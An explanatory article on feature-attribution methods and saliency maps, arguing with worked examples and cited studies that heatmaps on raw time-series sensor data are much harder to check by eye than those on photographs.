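# Why saliency maps for time series are harder to check by eye than those for images

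## Saliency maps and what it takes to check one

A saliency map, often called a heatmap, overlays importance scores on the input to a machine-learning model. It colours the parts that supposedly drove one particular output, such as the pixels behind the label "dog" or the stretch of a heartbeat recording behind the label "arrhythmia". An attribution method computes the scores. Doctors and engineers want these maps mainly as a check, because a model can reach the right answer for a bad reason and its accuracy won't reveal that. Most people then judge the map itself by visual review, which means looking at it and asking whether it makes sense.

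When a heatmap is laid over a photograph of a dog, a viewer can see at once whether the colour sits on the animal or on the lawn, and colour on the lawn gives reason for doubt. It is harder to check a heatmap on a quarter-second of vibration from a motor sensor, which a neural network has labelled "bearing fault". At 12,000 readings a second, the plot has 3,000 densely packed points, some of them red, and most viewers cannot tell whether those are the right ones. People grasp a photo or a text instinctively, but Rojat, Puget and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on Time Series Data*, point out that they are not used to seeing temporal data as a curve plotted against time. According to Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Get Me Wrong*, even a domain expert cannot easily judge whether a map on a time series reflects the model's reasoning.

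### The scores and where they come from

A time series is an ordered set of measurements. With $T$ time steps and $H$ channels (such as the leads of an electrocardiogram or the axes of an accelerometer), it forms an $H \times T$ grid of numbers. The model $f$ turns this grid $x$ into one number $f(x)$, the score for the class in question, such as "fault". An attribution method returns a grid of the same shape, with one score for each value in $x$. To simplify the formulas, we number the values in a single list, $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_d$.

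The oldest method in common use is the plain gradient, $\partial f / \partial x_i$, which measures how fast the output changes when value $i$ changes slightly and all other values stay fixed. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network. Its well-known flaw is that it can be zero for an input that has changed the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 2, but the function is flat at $x = 2$, so the gradient there is zero and the only input gets no credit.

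Gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the value it belongs to: $x_i \cdot \partial f / \partial x_i$. Integrated gradients, the method Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed, repairs the flat spot by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a reference input $x'$, the baseline, to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

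The scores then add up exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In the flat-spot example with baseline 0, the input gets a score of 1, which is the whole change. The baseline stands for "no signal", and for photographs it is usually a black image. A heartbeat recording has no obvious equivalent. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) uses the resting electrocardiogram as a neutral state.

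Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and hands it back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

A common variant, LRP-ε, adds a small constant to the denominator to keep the division stable. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that LRP-ε is equivalent to gradient × input in any network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, provided the constant is small enough to neglect.

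LIME and SHAP need no access to the network's interior. LIME makes many altered copies of the input with some parts removed, records the model's output for each, and fits a weighted linear model whose coefficients are the scores. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. It considers every order in which the features could be added to the input one by one, and gives feature $i$ the average change in output when it is added. An exact calculation takes $2^d$ evaluations for $d$ features, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. The KernelSHAP version therefore estimates the values from a sample of subsets. Both methods require someone to choose a replacement for each "removed" reading, and zero is itself a real reading on most sensors.

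Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which slide small filters along the input. It takes the last layer of filter outputs $A^k$, weights each by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, and keeps the positive part of the sum, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k)$. That layer usually has far fewer positions than the input, so the software stretches the result to the input's size. On a time series, the map therefore highlights a span of readings rather than scoring each one separately.

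These methods are not new, but they are still standard. *GRAIL* (2026), a method built for time series, includes integrated gradients, gradient × input and KernelSHAP among its baselines.

### Four time points by hand

A linear model makes the arithmetic visible. Let the signal have four time points and let

$$f(x) = 2.0\,x_1 + 0.3\,x_2 - 1.5\,x_3 + 1.0\,x_4$$

The gradient of a linear model is its list of weights. Suppose the signal is nearly flat except for one tall peak at the second point.

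| Time point | Value | Weight (= gradient) | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −1.5 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The output is 2.4, and the peak accounts for 1.5 of it, or 62.5%, although its weight is the smallest of the four. Ranking the points by the size of the gradient gives the order 1, 3, 4, 2, and ranking them by gradient × input gives the exact reverse. Heatmaps made with these two methods would therefore have their brightest spots in different places, even for the same model and signal.

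The two maps measure different things, so neither is wrong. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) explains that the gradient measures sensitivity, or how much the output would change if the input changed, while gradient × input measures how much the input's actual value contributed to the output. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with an investment example. Suppose capital after ten years is 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The next dollar should go into the second. But if $100,000 is in the first and $1,000 is in the second, the first supplies $105,000 of the final $115,000.

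How much a point "contributed" depends on what its value is compared with, and these scores compare it with zero. Suppose this sensor reads 5.0 at the second time point in every recording, whether the machine is healthy or faulty. The peak then doesn't help tell the two apart. Integrated gradients here multiplies each weight by the difference between the reading and its baseline. If the baseline is 5.0 for point 2 and zero for the other points, the peak's score falls from 1.5 to 0 and the other three scores stay the same.

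Real signals often have such a peak; every normal heartbeat has one. Multiplying by the input ties the size of a score to the height of the curve, whatever the model computes. Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues measured this bias on electrocardiograms in *Beyond Local Inspection* (2026). *Robust Explainability* (2021) describes the input here as a filter that does not depend on the model. On photographs, this filter sharpens the map, which tends to make it look better. Ancona and colleagues note that nobody has established how much of the sharpness comes from the photograph itself.

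### Faithful and plausible are different properties

People easily confuse two senses in which a saliency map can be good. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it reflects the model's actual reasoning. (Other papers call faithfulness "fidelity" or "correctness".) A saliency map is plausible to the extent that it matches what the viewer already expected to matter. An explanation can have either property without the other. In their view, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since a judge or a doctor will act on it.

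They therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, because "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". They extend the argument to regions that humans have marked in advance as the correct evidence, since those show what a model should use rather than what it does use. They also distrust evidence that users make better decisions when given the explanation. For example, a system might highlight random content words in a text whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when the highlighting looked sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

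This position is strict, but visual review still has value under it. It is reasonable to ask whether a model's evidence agrees with medical knowledge, which is a question about plausibility. But the answer applies to the model only if the map is faithful.

Faithfulness also covers more than one quantity. Ancona and colleagues compared two maps for a network that had recognised a handwritten zero. Integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty middle of the digit, while occlusion, which blanks one pixel at a time and records the change in output, did not. A viewer might well prefer the integrated gradients map, since an empty middle is a good clue to a zero. When the researchers deleted pixels in the order each map ranked them, occlusion's top pixels changed the output more at first, but after about 20 deletions the integrated gradients ranking had the larger effect. They interpret this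 to mean that occlusion better captures the effect of single pixels and integrated gradients better captures the effect of pixels acting together. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) addresses the general problem that established measures of faithfulness can rank opposite explanations of the same output as better. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be strictly faithful and would rather ask whether one is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

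### Why there is no answer key

A classifier's label is easy to check, because a technician can open the motor and look for the cracked bearing. There is no comparable check for the saliency map. The crack establishes that the recording came from a faulty machine, but not which of the 3,000 readings the network relied on. The physics of the fault cannot establish that either. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) observe in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* that even where researchers know which features carry information, a model need not use them to be accurate. If a damaged bearing produces a dozen similar knocks in the window, a network could identify the fault from three of them, or from some side effect of the damage that no engineer would have thought to mark.

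Inspecting a network's weights cannot settle whether a saliency map is correct, because the weights determine the output for any input but not how to share the credit among the input values. Sarpong and Commey give a two-value example, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1, 1)$. With baseline $(0, 0)$, integrated gradients gives each value half the credit. With baseline $(1, 0)$, it gives all the credit to $x_2$. Both answers are defensible, even though the function is fully known. The problem arises because one score per value is too little to describe values that act jointly. Ancona and colleagues proved that, unless the model behaves linearly, none of the methods they compared (gradient × input, integrated gradients, LRP-ε, DeepLIFT and occlusion) can give scores that correctly add up to the effect of removing every possible group of values.

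Researchers therefore often rely on what is already known about a signal to decide what a correct map should highlight. *TimeSAE* (2026) acknowledges that true feature importance is rarely available, and for its arrhythmia data it treats the QRS interval, the sharp central spike of the heartbeat, as the correct explanation. That is sensible, but a network might classify the same recordings from something else, and a map that showed this faithfully would then score lower. Sarpong and Commey raise this objection to overlap scores in general, which mix plausibility with faithfulness. A map can match the marked region perfectly even though the model relied on something outside it. Many signals lack even this kind of reference. Of the real datasets in *GRAIL*, the heartbeat recordings come with waves marked by cardiologists, while the two industrial sensor datasets, FordA and Wafer, have no marked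 regions.

### Two unknowns and one picture

A saliency map depends on both a model and an attribution method, so an error in the map may come from either. Sundararajan and colleagues note that the two kinds of error are hard to separate. Tests that alter the input add a third possibility, because the output may change only because the altered data is unusual. Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical test that could tell these causes apart, so they turned to mathematical axioms instead. The axioms rule out certain defects in a method, but they cannot guarantee that a particular map is correct, and the map still depends on the chosen baseline.

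Suppose every faulty recording in a training set came from one workshop with a faint electrical hum, and the network learned to detect the hum. The network has learned a shortcut, a pattern that works on the data at hand but will fail elsewhere. A faithful saliency method colours the whole window faintly, because the hum is everywhere. The engineer expected the map to highlight the knocks, so he or she concludes that the method is broken. A second method mostly follows the height of the curve and depends little on the network. It colours the knocks because they happen to be tall, and the engineer approves of both the method and the model. Both judgments are wrong, and the engineer has rejected the only map that could have revealed the hum.

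Saliency maps for photographs can be ambiguous in the same way. Sundararajan and colleagues show a butterfly picture in which integrated gradients also highlights pixels on the leaf. Those pixels may be an artifact of the method, or the leaf may have helped the network. A map that looks right is no easier to interpret, since some methods produce tidy outlines that depend more on the photograph's edges than on the network. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), researchers flipped the labels of 10% of the training images in a birds-versus-dogs task. They then compared the resulting model's maps for the mislabelled images with maps from a model that had learned the correct labels. On a similarity index where 1 means identical, the pairs scored between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method tested. The methods may be insensitive to what a model has learned, or both models may have used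 the pixels of the animal and attached different names to it. The maps alone can't show which explanation is right, but in either case a sensible-looking map failed to reveal a bad label.

Gumpfer and colleagues run 13 attribution methods on the same trained model for each heart condition, so any difference between the maps must come from the methods. This comparison shows that some methods are further from medical expectation than others, but it doesn't show what the model used. Agreement between the methods wouldn't show that either. Gumpfer and colleagues concede that if all the methods highlighted a region that no guideline mentions, a shortcut in the model would look the same as a bias shared by the methods. A shared bias is plausible because several of the methods are closely related and multiply some form of gradient by the input or by its distance from a baseline.

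## What a viewer can and cannot check in an image heatmap

A person judging a heatmap on a photograph of a dog recognises the dog and expects the evidence for "dog" to lie on the animal, not on the lawn. They then compare the region they expected with the coloured region. If the two roughly coincide, they accept the map, and if not, they reject it or start to doubt the model. They do most of this without noticing. Their expectation, called the human prior, comes from what they know about dogs, not from the network, so visual review tests whether the map is plausible.

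The user study in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* shows people reasoning this way. Its 54 participants acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They looked at dog photographs with predicted breeds and heatmaps, rated how likely they were to recommend the model, and gave a reason. When the model was sound, 30% of participants with gradient maps gave as a reason that the map had marked the part of the picture they expected, as did 40% of those with maps from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the picture.

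Researchers still use such judgements to compare explanations. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with at least a year of computer vision experience each rated 60 image-map pairs. They scored whether each map was sufficient to understand the model's decision and whether it made them trust the classification. High ratings mean that the students found the maps convincing, but a map unrelated to the network could also have convinced them.

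### Mistakes a viewer can see

The best-known success of visual review comes from PASCAL VOC, a public collection of photographs for testing image classifiers. Roughly one fifth of its horse pictures have a watermark in the lower left corner, according to *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020). *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the organisers and participants of the PASCAL VOC challenge overlooked the watermarks for years. Yet a heatmap on a single test picture can be enough to expose the problem.

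*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) describes how researchers followed up such a map, which highlighted the watermark. When they edited the watermark out, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. They then added the watermark to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, and the classifier labelled the car a horse. The heatmap gave reason to suspect that the classifier relied on the watermark, but the edits were needed to confirm it. The classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older type. A neural network that the researchers examined for comparison mostly used the objects themselves.

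*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, describes another classifier whose explanations exposed a flaw. The model was deliberately bad and labelled an animal "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise. Graduate students first saw ten of its predictions without explanations. More than a third of them trusted the model, and slightly less than half named snow as something it might be using. More of them named snow after seeing the explanations.

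These shortcuts were easy to spot because they were visible in the picture under review, occupied their own part of it, and were things the viewer knew weren't part of a horse. A hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray is just as easy to recognize as irrelevant. For *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues pasted such a tag onto the hand X-rays of all children before puberty and trained a model to estimate bone age. They tested four attribution methods by comparing their heatmaps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 on a similarity index where 1 means identical.

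But colour on the tag doesn't prove that the model uses it. The researchers repeated the comparison with models that ignored the tag, and the methods often highlighted it anyway, so a viewer who rejected models for colour on the tag would often have rejected sound ones too. In a dog-breed task, plain gradient maps scored 0.71 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the model that did not.

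### Mistakes that stay hidden

The picture a viewer checks may not contain the shortcut that the network learned. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a sheep-and-cow classification task in which researchers planted a coloured patch as a shortcut. The network later mistook a sheep for a cow in a picture without the patch. A Grad-CAM map of that picture could not reveal the cause because there was no patch to highlight.

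The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports a partial exception. Every training picture of a car had a small white marker in its top-left corner. In test pictures with the marker, the brightest point fell on it in 96% of plain saliency maps and all Grad-CAM maps. In pictures without the marker, the brightest point still fell on that corner in 56% of plain saliency maps and 92% of Grad-CAM maps. The textbook counts these results in favour of Grad-CAM. But a viewer who doesn't know about the marker sees only colour on an empty corner and may well dismiss it as noise.

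Other shortcuts have no outline. Adebayo and colleagues cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner used for each X-ray. If a scanner changes the grain or contrast of the whole picture, no region stands out for a heatmap to mark. In their own experiments, they blurred the backgrounds of one class of pictures, and none of the attribution methods reliably revealed that the model depended on the blur.

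They also asked 200 people, some of whom had been warned which shortcuts to look out for, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. For a model that relied on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3, the middle of the scale, with SmoothGrad heatmaps, whether or not participants had been warned. The only group that clearly rejected the model, with a median of 2, had been warned and used a different tool, TCAV, which measures how strongly a model responds to a concept that the user names in advance. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts.

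In the 54-person study, participants firmly rejected models that had been trained on mislabelled data or had scrambled weights. They did so mostly because the predicted dog breeds were wrong, and rarely cited the heatmaps. Only someone who knows dogs would notice that a predicted breed was wrong.

### An edge detector can pass the same inspection

The influential paper *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that visual review can mislead. It compared heatmaps from common attribution methods with the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that traces sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector has no training data and no access to the classifier, yet its output looked very similar to some of the heatmaps, and the outlines often coincided with the parts of the object that a person would think relevant.

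The researchers designed two randomisation tests to distinguish heatmaps that depend on the model from those that only look good. In the first test, they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output layer down, until no learned weights were left. After each step, they compared the new heatmap with the original. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others intact. In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network has learned no real connection between pictures and labels, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a properly trained one.

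Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. This method computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which gives crisp, attractive outlines. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, also failed.

When gradient × input and integrated gradients were applied to a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline remained visible even after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, because both methods multiply by the input. Yet once the top layers were random, the rank correlation between the old and new scores, counting their signs, fell to about zero. A viewer would still have seen a bird and accepted the map.

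Even a plain gradient can trace edges. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues show this with a tiny network that slides one $3 \times 3$ filter $w$ over a grey picture, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at pixel $p$ is then

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p} = \sum_{q \in N(p)} a_q\, w_{q-p}$$

where $N(p)$ is the block of nine pixels centred on $p$, $w_{q-p}$ is the filter weight that links $p$ to the result at $q$, and $a_q$ is 1 if that result is positive and 0 otherwise. In a uniform patch of sky, all nine values of $a$ are the same, so every pixel gets the same score. At the edge of a wing the pattern of ones and zeros changes, and the score changes with it. The outline of the wing can therefore appear in the map even if the filter is random and the network has never learned what a bird is.

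*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* reports a similar case, in which gradient maps for pictures of clothing were computed with two networks, one for clothing and one for handwritten digits. Both maps looked like the garment, and they scored 0.70 on the visual similarity index. But the rank correlation between their pixel scores was 0.001, which means the two maps ranked the importance of the pixels in almost unrelated orders.

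A randomisation test can only detect a method that ignores the model, so a method that passes may still be unfaithful in other ways. Researchers who later applied the tests to time series have also had to deal with criticism of the tests themselves. The 2018 comparison still shows that a map can satisfy a viewer without containing any information about the classifier.

### Whether heatmaps help people judge a classifier

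If heatmaps convey something useful about a classifier, seeing them should help people notice its errors. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) reports a test of this with 320 lay participants. Each saw a picture, the classifier's label and its confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Half judged images from ImageNet, which covers 1,000 mostly everyday categories, and half judged images from Stanford Dogs, which covers 120 breeds.

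One group got no further help. Two groups also saw heatmaps, one group's made with Grad-CAM and the other's with extremal perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that maximises the classifier's confidence. A fourth group saw a heatmap from a program that finds the most eye-catching object in a picture and does not use the classifier. The last group saw the three most similar training pictures with the same label. The test pictures included misclassified ones and "adversarial" ones, which the researchers had altered slightly to fool the classifier.

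| What participants saw besides the label and confidence | ImageNet, % correct | Dogs, % correct | Unaltered dog pictures with a wrong label, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 | 41.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 | 39.5 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 | 32.5 |
| Eye-catching object, classifier ignored | 72.1 | 61.7 | 46.2 |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1 | 57.2 | 33.0 |

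On ImageNet the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly, so the object finder's maps, which don't depend on the classifier, were about as useful as the two kinds that explain it. The researchers also estimated accuracy for ImageNet's natural mix of easy and hard pictures, without adversarial ones. It was 80.8% for the classifier alone with a confidence threshold, 84.8% for people who saw the classifier's confidence, and up to 88.8% for people who also saw a heatmap. Heatmaps helped a little in that setting, but so did the object finder's maps, which suggests that some of the benefit came from drawing attention to the main object rather than from insight into the classifier.

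On dogs, extremal perturbation made people significantly worse at judging labels. It raised the share of labels they accepted on unaltered pictures from 67% to 73%, but the last column of the table shows where they did worse. A heatmap tends to cover the dog whether or not the predicted breed is right. A lay viewer who expects colour on the dog therefore accepts the label, even though the map seldom singles out the feature that would distinguish a Gordon setter from a mountain dog.

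Nguyen and colleagues also measured how much each heatmap overlapped with a box that people had drawn around the object, which is a common automatic score for heatmaps. The correlation between this score and participants' accuracy was highest for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, at 0.22, and close to zero in the other cases. How well a heatmap matched human expectations was therefore a poor predictor of how useful it was, even to humans.

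Results from similar experiments vary widely. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of image heatmaps from 52 publications. Of these, 47 compared showing a heatmap with showing no explanation. Heatmaps helped in 55% of the 47 studies, made no difference in 70% and did harm in 30%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one study can report several outcomes. Müller warns against reading much into them, as they do not reflect the size of the effects. The review also set no minimum standard of quality, and only about half of the 68 studies reported statistical analyses.

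Across tasks, heatmaps helped people most consistently when they had to find out whether a model relied on something it shouldn't. Heatmaps rarely helped them classify the pictures themselves, and did not help them understand why a model confused two similar fox species. Müller attributes this to the fact that a heatmap shows where the evidence is in the image but not how the model used it. Location is enough to reveal that a model relied on a watermark, but it usually doesn't show what distinguishes two foxes.

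Müller counts both dog-breed studies by Adebayo's group as evidence that heatmaps help detect bias, while the group itself stresses that participants failed to reject the biased models. Both readings fit the data, since participants rated the biased models lower, but not by enough for a safe decision.

### The same difficulty in medical images

In Müller's review, 69% of the studies used general collections of everyday photographs that laypeople can classify easily. Heatmaps usually did not improve experts' diagnoses from medical images, and they did not help experts find mines in sonar images. In one medical study, heatmaps led physicians to see disease in healthy patients. Müller found only one study that compared experts with different levels of experience. In that study, the more experienced radiologists benefited more from finely detailed maps than from coarse ones.

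Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, trained a network to classify breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or lesion-free, and explained its decisions with seven attribution methods. On a malignant example, every method that explains a particular class put colour on the lesion. A radiologist could reasonably have accepted all of these maps, but most other people could not have judged any of them, even though the scan is an image, because they don't know what a lesion looks like on MRI.

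The researchers then removed the highest-ranked parts of each scan step by step and recorded how quickly the network's confidence fell. A lower score means a faster fall, which this measure treats as a sign of a more faithful map. Over the whole test set, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and a related method, HiResCAM, scored 0.417, compared with 0.512 for a random order. But Grad-CAM had produced the most diffuse map of the class-specific methods on the malignant example, so a reviewer who preferred neat colouring on the lesion would have marked down one of the two best-scoring methods.

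The maps for the scan without a lesion differed widely and were even harder to check, because there was no target region to compare them with. Grad-CAM and another method, Gradient Attention Rollout, had equal scores but visibly different maps. A radiologist's training helps little here, since the absence of a tumour has no particular location in the image. The network classified only 57% of the test scans correctly, which limits the study's findings. The study also included no radiologists, so it shows how the maps behave but not how readers respond to them.

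A viewer's ability to check a heatmap therefore depends on how well they know the content and whether that knowledge tells them where to look, rather than on whether the file is an image. The evidence that familiarity matters is mostly indirect. Nguyen and colleagues asked participants before each picture whether they already knew the category. Accuracy differed between familiar and unfamiliar categories by at most about six percentage points on ImageNet and by almost nothing on dogs. But every participant had just read a definition and seen three example pictures, which would have narrowed the gap.

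Viewers know roughly where the evidence in an everyday photograph should lie, which makes visual review more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. If a heatmap colours a watermark, a viewer can quickly edit the picture to settle whether the model relies on it. Colour on the horse is weak evidence that the map is faithful, because an edge detector would highlight the horse too, just as a faithful map of a sound model would. Neither Müller's review nor the experiments with planted shortcuts included time series, and Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings carry over. But someone who doesn't know where the evidence in a vibration signal should lie cannot notice that a heatmap has put it in the wrong place, so visual review is even weaker for time series than for images.

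## Why people have few expectations about raw sensor signals

The jagged line in the quarter-second motor recording looks much the same from one end to the other, and it has no recognisable parts like the dog and the lawn in the photograph. Most viewers therefore don't expect the saliency map to highlight any particular region, so they can't check it by eye as they would the photograph's map.

In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series* (2019), Schlegel, Arnout and colleagues described raw time series as "hardly interpretable even by domain experts" and ruled out evaluating explanations by inspecting them alongside the raw data. Ismail and colleagues (2020) wrote that for multichannel recordings "we cannot rely on human perception" as one would with images or text. Rojat and colleagues (2021) more cautiously suggested that human judgement of explanations "may have less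 potential" for time series than for images and text. Löffler and colleagues wrote in the 2025 journal version of their paper that saliency methods "fall short when applied to time series".

These are informed opinions, and they are partly based on one another. In *Time Series Model Attribution Visualizations as Explanations*, Schlegel and Keim (2021) repeat that such heatmaps are hard to interpret even for experts, but they cite the 2019 paper, which tested attribution methods computationally, without human viewers. The opinions are probably right for most signals. To see why, we can consider what a heatmap on a signal would have to show, and then the few studies that showed such heatmaps to people.

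### Parts without names

In 2020, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues, in *How Can I Explain This to You?*, showed 455 online participants pairs of explanations for a model's prediction and asked which was better. The inputs were small photographs, tweets, one-second recordings of spoken words and electrocardiograms of single heartbeats. To screen out careless participants, the researchers also asked whether they agreed with the prediction. Participants could answer this from the input alone for photographs, tweets and speech. For heartbeats, the researchers supplied the correct label and asked only whether the prediction matched it. They thought the average participant was unlikely to have enough insight into the signal, even though they had chosen electrocardiograms as a type of sensor data relatively familiar to ordinary people.

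Speech is also a time series, but people understand it effortlessly when they hear it, so they expect an explanation to concern the words rather than the waveform. In a study reported in *Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process* (2021), participants listened to voice clips, judged the speaker's emotion and thought aloud about the explanations they saw. One participant felt that the saliency map "should highlight all words", and another would have preferred the colour on the text. A third took the colour bar to show how the speaker's tone rose and fell, which suggests that the participant had mistaken importance scores for a property of the sound.

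People also have expectations about a time series when its variables have familiar meanings. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series* (Saluja, Malhi and colleagues, 2021) forecasts the number of deals a Finnish consultancy would close from its earlier sales activities, and reports that LIME and SHAP explanations greatly helped laypeople understand the forecasts. Most people have some idea of how sales activity might lead to a sale, so they can judge whether an explanation that credits it makes sense. Individual readings from a raw sensor have no everyday meaning, so very few people have any idea what an accelerometer's 1,412th reading should contribute to a prediction of "bearing fault". Saliency maps for time series are therefore hardest to check by eye when the data are raw sensor readings.

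### Meaning lies between the points

A single sensor reading means little by itself. The useful information is usually in how readings relate to each other, such as whether the temperature is climbing, how long the pause between two heartbeats lasts, or whether a knock returns at regular intervals. A standard heatmap, however, gives each reading its own score.

Suppose a model monitors the temperature of a bearing by subtracting the first reading from the second, $f(x) = x_2 - x_1$. If the readings are 20.0 and 20.5 degrees, the output is 0.5. Gradient × input gives the first reading a score of −20.0 and the second a score of +20.5. The heatmap therefore shows two strong, opposing colours, each about forty times the size of the output, and does not look like a rise of half a degree. On a hotter day, with readings of 30.0 and 30.5, both colours would be about 50% stronger, although the rise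 and the output are the same. Integrated gradients with a constant baseline of 20.0 gives tidier scores of 0 and 0.5 on the first day, but it colours only the second reading, although the rise depends on both.

An interval also has no single obvious place to highlight. If a network flags a recording because one heartbeat came late, a heatmap could reasonably colour the beat before the pause, the beat after it, or the flat line in between. A viewer who expected one of these would be wrong to reject a map that showed another.

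The arrangement of parts matters in photographs as well as in sensor signals. When a saliency map highlights the eyes and mouth in a photograph, the viewer can recognise a face because they already know how its parts are arranged. With an unfamiliar signal, the viewer would have to learn the arrangement from the map, which does not show it.

### Whether one score per point is too little

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* generalizes this observation. This preprint from July 2026 argues that the reasoning of a time series model is relational, so giving each reading a single importance score discards the structure that needs explaining. The preprint gives two accounts of the problem that do not fit together well. The abstract says the main fault is the way existing methods compute the scores, "not the scalar format itself". A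 later section calls the failure representational, because a single number cannot record which other variables an influence depends on.

The evidence consists of three tiny forecasting models, each with two readings, $x_1$ and then $x_2$. In the data, $x_2$ equals $\delta x_1$ plus random noise for the first two models, and exactly $\delta x_1$ for the third. The preprint tests whether each method gives $x_1$ a score of zero when the model does not use it directly.

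| What the model computes | Correct score for $x_1$ | KernelSHAP | Plain gradient | FIT | Dynamask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta x_2$ | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| $\beta x_2 + \gamma x_1$ | above 0 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| $\beta x_2 + \gamma(x_2 - \delta x_1)$, where $x_2 = \delta x_1$ | 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

FIT and Dynamask are attribution methods designed for time series. FIT replaces a reading with a value that is likely given the other readings, and Dynamask learns which readings it can blur without changing the output. Like the older methods, both give one score per reading. FIT misses the direct influence in the second model. Dynamask gets all three verdicts right, although it gives one influence a score of only 0.01. These results are evidence against the broader claim that single scores must fail, but they fit the abstract's claim that the computation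 causes the failure.

Even that version has weaknesses. The preprint includes a proof sketch that SHAP must give $x_1$ a nonzero attribution in a model like the first one, yet KernelSHAP gave it 0.00 in the experiment. The third model is also a doubtful test. Its extra term is always zero in the data, so the preprint counts any attribution to $x_1$ as an error. But the gradient correctly shows that the output would change if the usual link between the readings broke, and a fault in a machine may break that link. The preprint's definition of a direct influence is also a problem, because a reading counts only if it still carries information about the output once all the other readings are known. When $x_2$ is an exact multiple of $x_1$, each reading can be calculated from the other, so by that definition neither influences the output, even though the output varies with both.

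A narrower form of the representational claim does hold, and showing it requires no forecasting data. Suppose a signal has two peaks of height 1. One model outputs the average of the two heights, and another outputs their product, so it responds only when both peaks are present. Both models output 1. With a flat line at zero as the baseline, integrated gradients and exact Shapley values both give each peak a score of one half under either model. But if one peak disappears, the first model's output falls to one half and the second's falls to zero. The heatmaps for the original signal are identical, so a viewer cannot tell from them which rule a model uses.

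Nothing in this example depends on time, so the two peaks could just as well be two patches of a photograph. A score per point can show which parts of an input took part in a relation, but not the relation itself. This is a bigger problem for a raw signal because the viewer usually cannot infer the relation from the highlighted parts.

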